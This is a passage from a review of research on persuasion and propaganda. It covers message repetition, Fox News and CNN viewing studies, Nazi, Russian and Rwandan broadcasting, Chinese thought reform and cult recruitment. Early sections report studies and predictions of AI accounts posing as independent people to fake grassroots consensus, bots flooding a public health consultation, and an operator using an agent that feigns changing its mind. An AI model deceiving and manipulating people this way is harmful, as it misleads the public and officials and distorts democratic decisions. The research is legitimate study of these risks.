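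An experiment by Thomas Koch and Thomas Zerback suggests that repetition can increase both belief and irritation. Participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty appeared in it one, three, five or seven times. According to Hassan and Barber, repetition made the claim more believable, but readers also noticed the attempt to persuade them and trusted the speaker less, which partly offset the gain in belief. Koch and Zerback used a statistical model to separate the two effects, so the size of each is less certain than the overall result.

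People are more likely to use repeated hearings to examine an argument when the topic matters to them. Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004), in *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, compared responses to strong and weak arguments, since people who are thinking carefully should respond better to the strong ones. Repetition widened this gap when the topic was personally relevant and narrowed it when it was not. Repetition should therefore help a campaign with weak arguments mainly among people with little at stake.

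A language model might delay wear-out by rewording its point each time. It is unclear how much this would help change political attitudes. In a field trial by Velez and colleagues, weeks of covert arguments from one chatbot had little effect.

### The same case from several people

Repetition can also come from different speakers. In experiments published in 1981, Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty gave students several arguments for a proposal, either all from one person or each from a different person. Strong arguments persuaded more when they came from several people. Harkins and Petty attributed this "multiple-source effect" to listeners paying fresh attention to each new speaker and thinking more about the arguments. With weak arguments, the extra thought makes the message less persuasive. In 1987 they reported that the advantage disappeared when students believed the speakers had worked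 together as a committee, so the speakers had to seem independent.

It is sensible to give weight to independent agreement. Suppose people are twice as likely to report something when it is true as when it is false. Each independent report then doubles the odds that it is true, so five reports raise the odds from even to 32 to 1. If four of the five people are copying the fifth, the odds are only 2 to 1. Someone who mistakes the copies for independent reports will be far too confident, even if the rest of their reasoning is sound.

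*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) predicts that networks of AI accounts will exploit this mistake. Simple bots are easier to spot because they repeat the same message. Language models can adapt what each account writes to its audience, so that a coordinated campaign looks like spontaneous agreement among strangers, including some from opposing parties. If Harkins and Petty are right, the tactic will work only while the arguments remain convincing under the extra attention and nobody suspects that one operator runs all the accounts.

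Experiments with AI have tested parts of this prediction. The closest test is *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), in which 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Every group heard the same set of arguments. When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinion 0.51 points towards their position on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved it 0.16 points away. Five agents had no clear advantage over one, which is odd if the number of agents drives the effect. Each group had only about 30 people, so the result is only suggestive.

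Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found that agreement among AI advisers influenced people more than the number of advisers did. They asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then showed them advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Adding advisers did not consistently make people rely on them more. But when three advisers unanimously contradicted someone's income prediction, the person switched 84% of the time, compared with 44% when the advisers were split two to one. People whose first answer was right kept it 21% of the time against a unanimous and mistaken panel, and 60% of the time against a mistaken majority. The researchers did not assign unanimity at random, so the unanimous cases may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern is consistent with older studies of conformity, in which a single dissenter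 weakened the group's influence.

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people changed their attitudes more when a second AI agent in the conversation adopted the persuader's view than when it kept resisting. Before the second agent changed its mind, participants were less receptive than people who talked to the persuader without a second agent. An operator could therefore gain more from an account that pretends to change its mind than from another account that agrees from the start.

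Participants in the experiments by Tsuchiya and Baba and in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* knew they were dealing with AI, whereas accounts in a covert network would pose as people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. In groups that had to settle on a shared description, people were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI, but this reluctance shrank as the share of AI agents in the group rose. This result may not carry over to opinions on issues such as immigration, because choosing a description is a very different task.

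It is also uncertain how many accounts a network would need. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), a simulation without human participants, 5 or 20 AI agents had no detectable effect on a simulated population of 200, but even one agent could shift opinion in a population of 50 if enough people saw its posts. Simulated people may be easier or harder to sway than real ones, but the result again suggests that reach matters more than the number of accounts.

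A false consensus can also mislead officials who read the responses to a public consultation. Sarwar (2026), in *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies*, reports that researchers have documented large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation for the first time. The bots did not need to persuade the public if officials mistook their submissions for public opinion.

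## Months and years of propaganda and partisan media

Few of the experiments on repetition lasted more than a month, but a loyal viewer of a partisan news channel can hear the same side of an argument for years, and a child in a dictatorship may hear little else. If small effects add up over that time, experiments with a single article or advertisement badly underestimate how much the media can influence people. If people soon stop responding, or return to their old opinions whenever the messages pause, long exposure adds much less.

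People choose what to watch, so comparing a channel's viewers with everyone else cannot show whether the channel changed their views. Fox News viewers vote Republican more often than other Americans do, but many chose the channel because they were already Republicans. Researchers therefore look for cases in which something other than people's opinions determined what they saw or heard.

### Hills, textbooks and paid viewers

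Hills block broadcast signals, so two villages at the same distance from a transmitter can have very different reception. Researchers use terrain maps to calculate signal strength in each place, then compare places that are otherwise similar. Villagers don't choose the terrain that affects their reception, but a hill that blocks a signal may also keep out traders or soldiers, so researchers have to adjust for roads, altitude and distance to towns.

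Researchers can also compare places that introduce the same reform at different times. Suppose one province changes its high school textbooks in 2004 and another in 2006. Students who started in 2003 and 2004 used different books in the first province and the same books in the second. If the difference in opinion between the two year groups is 3 points larger in the first province, researchers attribute those 3 points to the books, provided nothing else changed for the same students at the same time.

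Researchers can also pay randomly chosen people to change what they watch or read. This gives the most reliable comparison but usually the shortest exposure, because paying people to watch an opposing channel for ten years would be very expensive.

### The arrival of Fox News

The best-known study of a partisan channel relies on the haphazard way Fox News spread across American towns. Rupert Murdoch launched the channel in October 1996. Most towns had only one cable company, which could carry a limited number of channels, so Fox had to persuade the companies one by one. By November 2000, AT&T's cable affiliates offered Fox News in 32.5% of the towns they served, while Adelphia, which signed an agreement later, offered it in 7.5%. Similar neighbouring towns therefore received the channel years apart.

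DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, collected election results and cable listings for 9,256 towns. For each town, they calculated how much the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996, when hardly anyone could watch Fox News, and 2000. They compared towns with and without Fox in the same congressional district or county, and adjusted for differences in the towns' residents and cable systems. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns that had Fox.

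DellaVigna and Kaplan ran the same comparison on earlier elections to check whether Fox had reached towns that were already becoming more Republican. Towns that had Fox by 2000 had not moved towards the Republicans any more than other towns between 1988 and 1992, or between 1992 and 1996.

Relatively few people watched Fox in 2000, so the effect on those who did must have been larger than 0.7 points. Its size depends on who counts as a viewer:

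| Towns compared within the same | Who counts as a viewer | Extra viewers where cable carried Fox | Republican gain | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional district | Anyone who watched in the past week | 12.7% of residents | 0.42 points | 3.4% |
| Congressional district | Anyone who watched for at least half an hour | 3.7% | 0.42 points | 11.6% |
| County | Anyone who watched in the past week | 8.6% | 0.69 points | 8.3% |
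| County | Anyone who watched for at least half an hour | 2.5% | 0.69 points | 28.3% |

Each persuasion rate is close to the Republican gain divided by the extra audience, because the adjustments for turnout and for people who already voted Republican almost cancel out. The stricter definition of a viewer gives a higher rate because the same votes are divided among fewer people. That rate is probably too high, since someone who watches for ten minutes a week can also be persuaded.

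Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox barely covered, so viewers seem to have changed their general outlook and not just their opinion of George W. Bush. Part of the gain came from people who would not otherwise have voted. The effect had not shrunk by 2004, but Fox was still on the air, unlike Rick Perry's advertisements, whose effect faded within a week. The Fox result shows that persuasion can last for years while the messages continue, but not that opinions stay changed after the messages stop.

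Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that DellaVigna and Kaplan had wrongly treated nearly 40% of the places they listed as lacking Fox in 2000. Those places did have it. More accurate records reduced the estimated effect to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. This is a little worrying, because random mistakes about who had the channel usually make an effect look smaller, so correcting them should have raised the estimate.

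Martin and Yurukoglu also used a new method, based on Fox's channel number, which works for later years, when nearly every cable system carried Fox. The number was low in some places and high in others, and people watch channels with low numbers more. Fox's number depended largely on when each cable system had expanded and which channels it had added first. It did not predict how a county had voted in 1996 or how much Fox the area's satellite subscribers watched. If cable companies had given Fox low numbers in places where people liked it, satellite subscribers in those places should have watched more Fox too.

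Where Fox's channel number was one standard deviation lower, people watched Fox for an average of 2.5 more minutes a week, which raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points. The average may hide large differences in viewing, which would make the size of this effect less surprising. If one person in 50 watched two extra hours a week and everyone else watched the same amount as before, the average would rise by 2.4 minutes. A 0.3-point gain would then mean that about 15% of the people who watched more changed their vote.

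In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu explained that these small changes in viewing are a way to measure Fox's influence, which becomes large when scaled up to the channel's whole audience. Martin and Yurukoglu used a statistical model to scale it up, and estimated that without Fox, the Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The estimated effect rose as Fox's audience grew and its coverage became more conservative. Taken literally, the last figure means that John McCain would have won about 40% of the vote in 2008 instead of 46%. These estimates are much less certain than the 0.3-point estimate, because the model has to fit devoted viewers who would find Fox on any channel as well as people who watch it because its channel number is convenient.

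### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had earlier found that campaign contact has almost no effect in general elections, tested what happens when regular Fox News viewers switch to CNN (*Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, 2025). They recruited 763 people who watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week and offered a random 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for four weeks (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*). They used quizzes to check that the group was paying attention, and told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that participants answered an average of 12.4 of the 15 questions correctly.

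Three days after the payments ended, the CNN group was less likely than the control group to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes. It was also less likely to believe that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot more police officers if Joe Biden won. Participants' ratings of Donald Trump fell by 3 points on a scale of warmth towards politicians. But their attitudes to climate change, race and policing hardly changed, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted.

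Participants disliked CNN at the start and did not come to like it, but they still learned from it, probably because it covered events that Fox left out. Broockman and Kalla call this selective reporting "partisan coverage filtering". During the experiment, for example, Fox barely mentioned that COVID-19 infection rates were much higher in the United States than elsewhere. Viewers who never hear about a politician's failure cannot hold it against the politician, even if they would judge it fairly.

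Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox and to their earlier opinions. Broockman and Kalla think Fox's coverage kept renewing its viewers' beliefs, which would mean the channel had a powerful continuing influence. But participants might have forgotten what they learned from CNN even if they hadn't gone back to Fox. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group that stopped watching both channels.

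In *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021), Guess, Barberá and colleagues tested a smaller change. During the 2018 midterm campaign, they gave people incentives to make either Fox News or the left-leaning HuffPost their browser's home page, and to change which accounts they followed on social media. According to Princeton University's account of the study, *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021), the HuffPost group read about one extra page a day and the Fox group nearly four, which took about two minutes. These changes lasted at least eight weeks. Participants briefly knew more about current events, but Guess and colleagues found little evidence that their opinions changed. Trust in the mainstream media fell in both groups and was still lower up to a year later. It is surprising that a few minutes of reading would affect trust for so long and change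 little else, so the result needs replicating.

Neither experiment contradicts the half-point change in votes that DellaVigna and Kaplan found. With about 350 people in each group, a simple comparison of vote shares has a margin of error of roughly 7 points. A study of thousands of towns can detect effects far too small to see in a few hundred people.

### Audiences that already lean the same way

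Governments that control broadcasting can leave people with less choice than viewers of Fox or CNN have. Germany provides an unusually good test of propaganda because control of the radio passed from a democratic government to the Nazis. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse access to radio. While the democratic government controlled political news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with better access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the stations broadcast Nazi propaganda, and the effect reversed during the campaign for the election that March. Permanent differences between the areas are unlikely to explain the reversal, because they would have been present both before and after Hitler took power.

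Once the Nazis were in power, radio helped them recruit party members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism had long been common, and backfired where it had historically been rare.

Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas found a similar pattern in Ukraine. In a 2018 paper, they studied places near the Russian border where terrain determined which homes could receive Russian television. In the 2014 elections, Russian television substantially increased support for pro-Russian parties and candidates. The effect was largest among people who already leaned strongly towards Russia. It was weaker among people with strong pro-Western views, and to some extent the broadcasts pushed them the other way.

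By contrast, the American campaign advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans. One possible reason for the difference is that Russian television carried the views of a foreign government that had just annexed Crimea, so viewers had much stronger grounds for trusting or rejecting it than an ordinary advertisement. If so, broadcasts could do real harm even when their average effect is near zero, by pushing two halves of a country further apart.

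Propaganda works best on people who already agree with it. It can give them a reason to act on their views. Someone can dislike a minority without joining a party that persecutes it, or feel close to Russia without voting for a pro-Russian candidate. But agreement helps only up to a point. Fox News had a smaller effect in Republican congressional districts, where, as DellaVigna and Kaplan point out, fewer people were left to convince.

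### Children and schools

The Nazis expected to have most influence on the young, and surveys taken half a century after the war suggest that they did. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used national surveys from 1996 and 2006. They defined committed anti-Semites as people who gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 4% of Germans qualified, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended. The share was less than half as high among people born in the 1920s or 1940s.

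Old age cannot explain this, because people born in the 1920s were older still. But they had also spent more time in Nazi schools and youth organisations, so if the theory is right, they should have held extreme views too. The women did hold such views more often than average, but the men did not. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the Nazi party's combat force, and died in the war. In support, they found fewer surviving men of that age from places with a record of anti-Semitic activity.

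Indoctrination also had a larger effect where prejudice already existed. Voigtländer and Voth compared places by how they had voted between 1890 and 1912, when several parties campaigned on hostility to Jews. They estimate that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed anti-Semite by about 4 percentage points in towns where those parties had won no votes, and by about 8 points where they had won 10%. So indoctrination seems to have worked on children even where there was little local prejudice, whereas radio propaganda aimed at the whole population backfired in such places.

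Voigtländer and Voth believe that schools and youth organisations had more influence than radio or cinema. Their evidence is indirect. Towns with more radio subscribers or cinema seats showed no larger increase in anti-Semitism among the children who grew up there. The Nazis controlled schools everywhere, so there are no towns without Nazi schooling for comparison. It is also hard to separate the effect of schooling from everything else that happened to these children, including bombing, defeat and the loss of their fathers. The radio and cinema result does not contradict Adena and colleagues, who studied what people did in the 1930s rather than what children still believed sixty years later.

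A Chinese textbook reform allows a closer comparison because provinces introduced the new high school curriculum in different years between 2004 and 2010. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) surveyed about 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared their opinions with the aims stated in government documents about the reform. Students who had studied the new books had more positive views of how China is governed, were more likely to regard the country as democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets.

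The textbooks were only one part of these students' education, and both the old and new versions had official approval, so any measurable effect years later is impressive. But evidence that the students behaved differently was mixed. Students at China's most selective university are also unusually good at learning the approved answers from textbooks, and some may have repeated them in the survey without believing them.

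### What rival sources change

One new source can have a large effect when all the others agree. Before Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2011) estimated that access to NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, more than ten times the effect of Fox News in 2000. The lack of other independent channels is probably only part of the reason for this difference, because Russian voters also had weak ties to parties, many of which were new. In the United States, Fox had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, which also suggests that competition weakens a biased source.

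Even so, people may not use rival sources when they become available. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half never activated it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Free access alone therefore had little effect on what the students knew or believed.

Chen and Yang also rewarded some students for answering quizzes about articles on the Chinese-language site of *The New York Times*. These students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. They learned about events that the Chinese media had censored, became more critical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy, and changed some of their plans. They passed only a little of this on to their roommates. The Chinese government can therefore tolerate considerable gaps in its internet controls,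 as long as most people don't look for political news. Broockman and Kalla based their experiment partly on this one, and their participants also had to be paid to watch the other side's coverage. Most of these Fox viewers went back to Fox, while the Beijing students kept reading foreign news, perhaps because the students had no strong loyalty to their previous sources.

Foreign media can even increase support for a dictatorship. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but those around Dresden lived too far from the transmitters. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) found that access to Western television made East Germans more satisfied with life under communism and with the regime. They argue that people mainly watched it for entertainment, which made life in a dull and restrictive country easier.

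### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the murder of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. The radio station RTLM encouraged the killing. Many accounts have given the station a central role, implying that its broadcasts turned ordinary people into murderers.

David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated the effect of the radio station RTLM on participation in the Rwandan genocide by comparing villages with good and poor reception. RTLM had two transmitters, and Rwanda is so hilly that reception varied a great deal between nearby places. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted for genocide crimes in each village, and adjusted for differences such as altitude and distance to roads. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the total, to the station. Reception increased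 killing by militias and by ordinary civilians. It also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and these spillovers accounted for more of the militia violence than the direct effect did.

The political scientist Scott Straus had argued in 2007 that the popular account exaggerates the radio's role. RTLM's signal did not cover the whole country, and killing began in some places it did not reach. Many of the most inflammatory broadcasts came after much of the violence had started. Most of the about 200 convicted perpetrators Straus interviewed said they joined in because local leaders or groups of men came to recruit them, not because of something they heard on the radio. He concluded that RTLM had some effect, mostly by reinforcing face-to-face pressure and helping the organisers coordinate.

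Perpetrators may not know what influenced them, and they have reasons to blame their leaders. But Straus's conclusion is compatible with an estimate of 10%, since other causes would then account for the remaining 90% of participation. The timing is harder to reconcile with the idea that months of broadcasts gradually taught listeners to hate.

Gordon Danning (2018) challenged the estimate, arguing that signal availability is a poor measure of who listened and that researchers should check such estimates against qualitative evidence about the audience and the violence. This is a reasonable demand, since many rural households had no radio, but it does not by itself refute the result. If few people in range listened, the comparison should tend to find a smaller effect, unless the hills that blocked the signal also affected the violence in some other way. Yanagizawa-Drott's adjustments partly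 address that concern but cannot rule out unmeasured differences. The figure of 51,000 is best read as a rough estimate of how much the station added to a campaign that the government, army and militias were already carrying out.

### Belief, coordination and fear

The spillovers in Rwanda are hard to explain by persuasion alone, because RTLM could not directly persuade people who did not hear it. However, militia members could learn from broadcasts where others were gathering and that the authorities would not punish them. People may act on such information without feeling any differently about the victims or the government.

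Suppose 100 people oppose a government, and each will protest only if they expect at least 30 others to come. If they expect 20, nobody protests, but if a broadcast convinces them that 40 others will come, they all go, even though nobody's opinion of the government has changed. A government can also prevent protests by making each opponent feel alone.

The political scientist Haifeng Huang argued in 2015 that much official propaganda is meant to show that a government has the money, staff and discipline to deal with opponents. A government can show this by filling every school and television channel with slogans, even if people don't believe them. Syrian propaganda under Hafez al-Assad described the president as the country's "premier pharmacist". The political scientist Lisa Wedeen (1999) explained that hardly anyone believed such claims, but by repeating them people showed one another that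 they would obey.

Huang tested the idea in a survey of Chinese university students. Students with more exposure to government propaganda were no more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was better at maintaining control and were less willing to take part in dissent. Because exposure in the survey was not random, he later ran experiments in which he randomly assigned some participants to see crude official propaganda. It lowered their opinion of the government but also made them less willing to protest. Measuring only their opinions or only their willingness to protest would have missed one of these effects.

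Changed belief is therefore easiest to identify when the threat has gone. Germans who expressed hatred of Jews in surveys in 1996 had nothing to fear or gain from the Nazis, so they probably believed what they said. It is much harder to tell why someone denounced a Jewish neighbour in the 1930s. The informer may have believed the broadcasts, wanted the neighbour's flat, or known that the police would now act on a denunciation.

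When communism ended in Eastern Europe, some beliefs outlasted obedience to the state. Kuran (1991) argued that many people had hidden their opposition because everyone around them seemed loyal. When enough of them protested in 1989, others saw that they were not alone, and governments that had controlled schools and broadcasting for forty years fell within weeks. But Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after reunification, former East Germans still wanted more state support for people than West Germans did, even after allowing for their lower incomes. They estimated that the difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear.

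## High-control groups and intensive indoctrination

A high-control group, often called a cult, regulates its members' contacts, information, time and conduct. Even under a dictatorship, people can still turn off the radio, and most can talk freely to someone they trust. In a religious commune or a prison cell, the people who deliver the message may also decide whom a person meets, what they read and when they sleep. If enough messaging can give people an entirely new set of beliefs, it should do so under such close control. But people in these settings are under so much other pressure that it is hard to tell how much of any change comes from the messages.

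### Chinese thought reform

After the Chinese Communists took power in 1949, they tried to change the beliefs of the whole population through a programme they called thought reform. They ran it in universities, offices and peasant organisations, and used its harshest form in prisons. The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" for it, and many Americans came to fear that the Communists had found an irresistible way to control the mind.

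The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton spent 17 months in Hong Kong, starting in 1954, studying thought reform. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) describes his interviews with 25 Westerners, about half of them missionaries, who had been through thought reform in prison, and 15 Chinese intellectuals, who had mostly been through it in universities or special colleges. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) uses interviews with 15 American civilians, conducted three to five years after their imprisonment.

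Lifton found the same sequence of pressures in all 25 Westerners' accounts. Officials accused the prisoners of spying, usually on flimsy or invented evidence, and held them for one to five years. They cut each prisoner off from the outside world and put him in a cell with people trying to prove their own reform by breaking down his resistance. They told a French doctor that he was not really a doctor, and put him in chains. They also made prisoners denounce friends and colleagues, which increased the prisoners' guilt and separated them further from their old lives.

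When a prisoner was close to collapse, the officials suddenly became kind. On Christmas Day, the judges offered one priest cigarettes and tea in a sunlit room and asked him for a really good confession. After this kindness, prisoners usually worked hard at confessing. They also spent long hours in group study, learning to describe their whole lives in Communist terms.

Officials persuaded prisoners partly through argument. Schein and colleagues explain how officials redefined ordinary acts as crimes, so that going to a party at a Western embassy became "establishing contact with spies". The accusations worked best when they contained some truth. One prisoner held out for two years, then began to think about a morning in 1948 when he had found a starved man dead on a friend's doorstep and mostly felt annoyed that it spoiled his day. He concluded that he really had been selfish, and later that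 he really had been a spy.

Nearly all the prisoners confessed, but few kept their new beliefs. Lifton considered only one of his 25 Westerners a truly successful convert. Three or four years after their release, most of them were more hostile to Communism than they had been before their arrest, although many still felt fear and guilt. Schein and colleagues had looked for people who had experienced the full force of thought reform, and a few of them had changed lastingly. These few had become more concerned about the poor, for instance, and more critical of American society, but even they had not transferred their basic loyalty to the Chinese Communists.

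The results were similar for American soldiers captured in the Korean War. More than 4,400 went home and 21 refused, most of whom later left China. Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning soldiers for the army, concluded that the indoctrination had not been very effective but the social control had. The captors undermined the prisoners' own groups, which made it hard to organise resistance, and most of the collaboration that followed involved no change of belief.

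These studies may underestimate what thought reform achieved in China, because everyone they studied had left the country. The Westerners went home to people who rejected Communism, and many of the Chinese had moved to Hong Kong because they reacted badly to the programme. Someone who stayed among believers might have kept the new beliefs for much longer. Schein and colleagues similarly predicted that former prisoners with changed attitudes would keep them if they found people at home who shared them.

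Lifton listed eight features of an environment like this, which many people have since used as a checklist for cults. He did not sort them into messages and control of surroundings, but most fall fairly clearly on one side:

| Lifton's feature | What it involves | Message or surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Controlling what people see, hear, read and say | Surroundings |
| Mystical manipulation | Arranging events so that they seem spontaneous or destined | Surroundings |
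| Demand for purity | Treating everything as wholly good or wholly evil, and shaming those who fall short | Both |
| Cult of confession | Making people expose their thoughts and past to the group | Surroundings |
| Sacred science | Presenting the doctrine as beyond question and scientifically exact | Message |
| Loading the language | Reducing hard problems to stock phrases | Message |
| Doctrine over person | Reinterpreting people's own experiences to fit the doctrine | Message |
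| Dispensing of existence | Deciding who has a right to exist and who does not | Both |

Lifton considered milieu control the most basic of his eight themes, because the others depend on it. For example, a stock phrase such as "bourgeois mentality" is a poor argument, but it is much more persuasive when nobody nearby is allowed to criticise it.

### From a weekend workshop to membership

The religious groups that alarmed Western parents in the 1970s did not usually lock anyone up. Researchers have studied one of them, the Unification Church, more closely than most. Sun Myung Moon founded it in South Korea in 1954. Its full-time members often lived together, spent long hours raising money and recruiting, and married partners Moon had chosen. Many were well educated, and their parents could not understand why they would want this life.

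Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, spent years studying the church, sometimes living in its centres. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls following more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left within two years. The Spectator's (1984) review of her book about the study puts the share still in the church after two years at 4%.

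The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found much the same in the United States. For *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he followed people (104, according to Barker) through a 21-day series of workshops.

| Stage | Barker, London area | Galanter, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the first workshop | 100% | 100% |
| Continued after the first two days | | 29% |
| Joined | 10% | 9% |
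| Full-time members two years later | 4% | |

Barker concluded that the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. This is right, but 4% is still a lot. An op-ed changes many more answers on a questionnaire, but it does not make one reader in 25 give up a career and spend two years selling flowers in the street. However, the 4% came from people who had already agreed to spend a weekend with a religious movement. Hardly any of them would have joined the Unification Church without meeting it, but some might have joined another demanding group instead, and neither study can show how many.

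The people who joined also seem to have been less happy than average. Galanter and colleagues (1979), in *The "Moonies"*, surveyed 237 members, who reported considerably more distress before their conversion than afterwards. This may be partly hindsight, because converts often remember their old lives as worse than they were. But the members' well-being when surveyed was also below that of other people of the same age and sex.

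Galanter's comparison of those who joined with those who dropped out late is more informative. Both groups accepted the church's teachings to the same degree and felt equally close to its members, but those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church. If this is right, believing the message was not enough to make people join, and ties outside the church kept many from joining. The comparison involves only about nine people who joined and 20 who left late, so it needs support from other research.

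Some of that support comes from John Lofland and Rodney Stark, who had observed an early group of Moon's followers on the American West Coast. *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) proposed a series of conditions for conversion. The first few concern the recruits, who feel lasting tension, look to religion to resolve it, come to see themselves as seekers and meet the group at a turning point in their lives. The others concern their relationships. Recruits form emotional bonds with members, lack strong ties outside the group or let them weaken, and then spend much of their time with members.

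When other researchers tried this model on other groups, most of its conditions mattered in some groups but not in others. Greil and Rudy, in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, concluded that only emotional bonds and intensive contact with members seemed indispensable. Lofland himself said he never meant the model to apply widely, as Breschel notes in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*. The finding about contact is also close to circular, because joining a group almost by definition means spending a lot of time with its members. The order of events is more revealing, since emotional bonds with members usually come before shared beliefs and often grow out of existing friendships, according to *Organizing Questions*, a teaching guide on new religious movements.

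In 1980, Stark and William Bainbridge published conversion rates from the records of Mormon missionaries in Washington State. About one contact in 1,000 led to a conversion when the missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, compared with about half when they met someone in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. They taught the same doctrine in both cases. Mormons presumably invited friends who already seemed interested, which would account for part of the difference, but a 500-fold difference is so large that friendship probably explains much of it too.

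High turnover kept the Unification Church small. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, estimates that it never had more than a few thousand members in the West in the late 1970s and 1980s, though the public thought there were far more. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, indignant listeners rang in. One of them, the chair of an anti-cult organisation, said he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both figures could be true, because most people who joined had since left. Barker also found that a large majority of the first members' children who had reached adulthood had left, despite growing up with the church's teachings. Unlike children in Nazi Germany, they lived in a society where most people thought those teachings were strange.

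### The dispute over brainwashing

In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in the jungle of Guyana. Most drank cyanide on Jones's orders, in a ritual the community had rehearsed. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, points out that nearly 300 of the dead were under 17 and that some of the adults may not have been willing. Even so, many of the adults did something that almost nobody would do in ordinary life. They did it thousands of miles from home, with armed guards around them and only other followers nearby.

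Many people thought only brainwashing could explain Jonestown. Some parents had already been paying "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children from religious groups and hold them until they gave up their faith. After Jonestown, the public became more sympathetic to deprogrammers.

The psychologist Margaret Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe gave the most influential academic version of the theory in 1986. They argued that newer groups could carry out thought reform without imprisoning people. These groups attacked people's confidence in their own judgement and emotions as well as their political opinions, and hid where the process was leading. A recruit might accept a dinner invitation, then a weekend and then a longer course, and come to depend on the group for friendship and housing before learning what it wanted.

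In the late 1990s, another sociologist, Benjamin Zablocki, shifted the argument from why people join to why they find it hard to leave. He accepted that few people join such groups and that many soon leave. But he argued that some of those who stay are brainwashed, and that the main effect is to make leaving seem unbearable. Someone who has been in a group for 15 years may have no savings, no recent employer and a family inside. They may also believe that God will punish them for leaving, but only because the group persuaded them of it. On Zablocki's account, then, persuasion matters most after a person has joined.

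Most sociologists of religion have rejected the brainwashing theory. James Richardson argued that it wrongly applied research on prisoners to groups that people could walk out of, and that courts were using it against unpopular religions. Introvigne, in *Brainwashing*, calls it circular because its supporters assume that nobody would freely accept such strange beliefs, conclude that the group must have brainwashed its members, and then use the brainwashing to explain the beliefs. Introvigne accepts that some religious groups commit serious crimes, but thinks prosecutors should charge them with those crimes.

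Both sides of the debate over brainwashing often cite the American Psychological Association's (APA) 1987 refusal to accept a report on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. A task force that the APA had asked Singer to lead earlier in the 1980s wrote the report. An APA board said it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed critical approach. The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, although opponents of the theory sometimes describe the decision as the APA's rejection of brainwashing. In the same year, the APA joined a court brief that attacked the theory, then withdrew because the task force's report was still under review. In 1990, a federal court in California refused to let Singer and Ofshe testify about thought reform because scientists had not generally accepted their theory.

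Both sides had some stake in the dispute. Singer and Ofshe worked as expert witnesses against religious groups, while some of their opponents, including Barker, went to conferences that the Unification Church paid for. For her own research, however, Barker insisted on independent funding and a full list of the church's British members so that she could sample them at random.

Introvigne's charge of circularity is fair when the only evidence for brainwashing is that a belief seems bizarre, but it does not work against Zablocki, who defines brainwashing by what a group does to its members. Barker's figures rule out a technique that works on almost everyone who attends a workshop, but they are little evidence about someone who has been a member for 15 years. Zablocki's version also has a weakness, because a happy member and a trapped one may both stay. To tell them apart, researchers would have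 to measure members' commitment and how hard it would be for them to leave, and see which better predicts who leaves.

### What former members report

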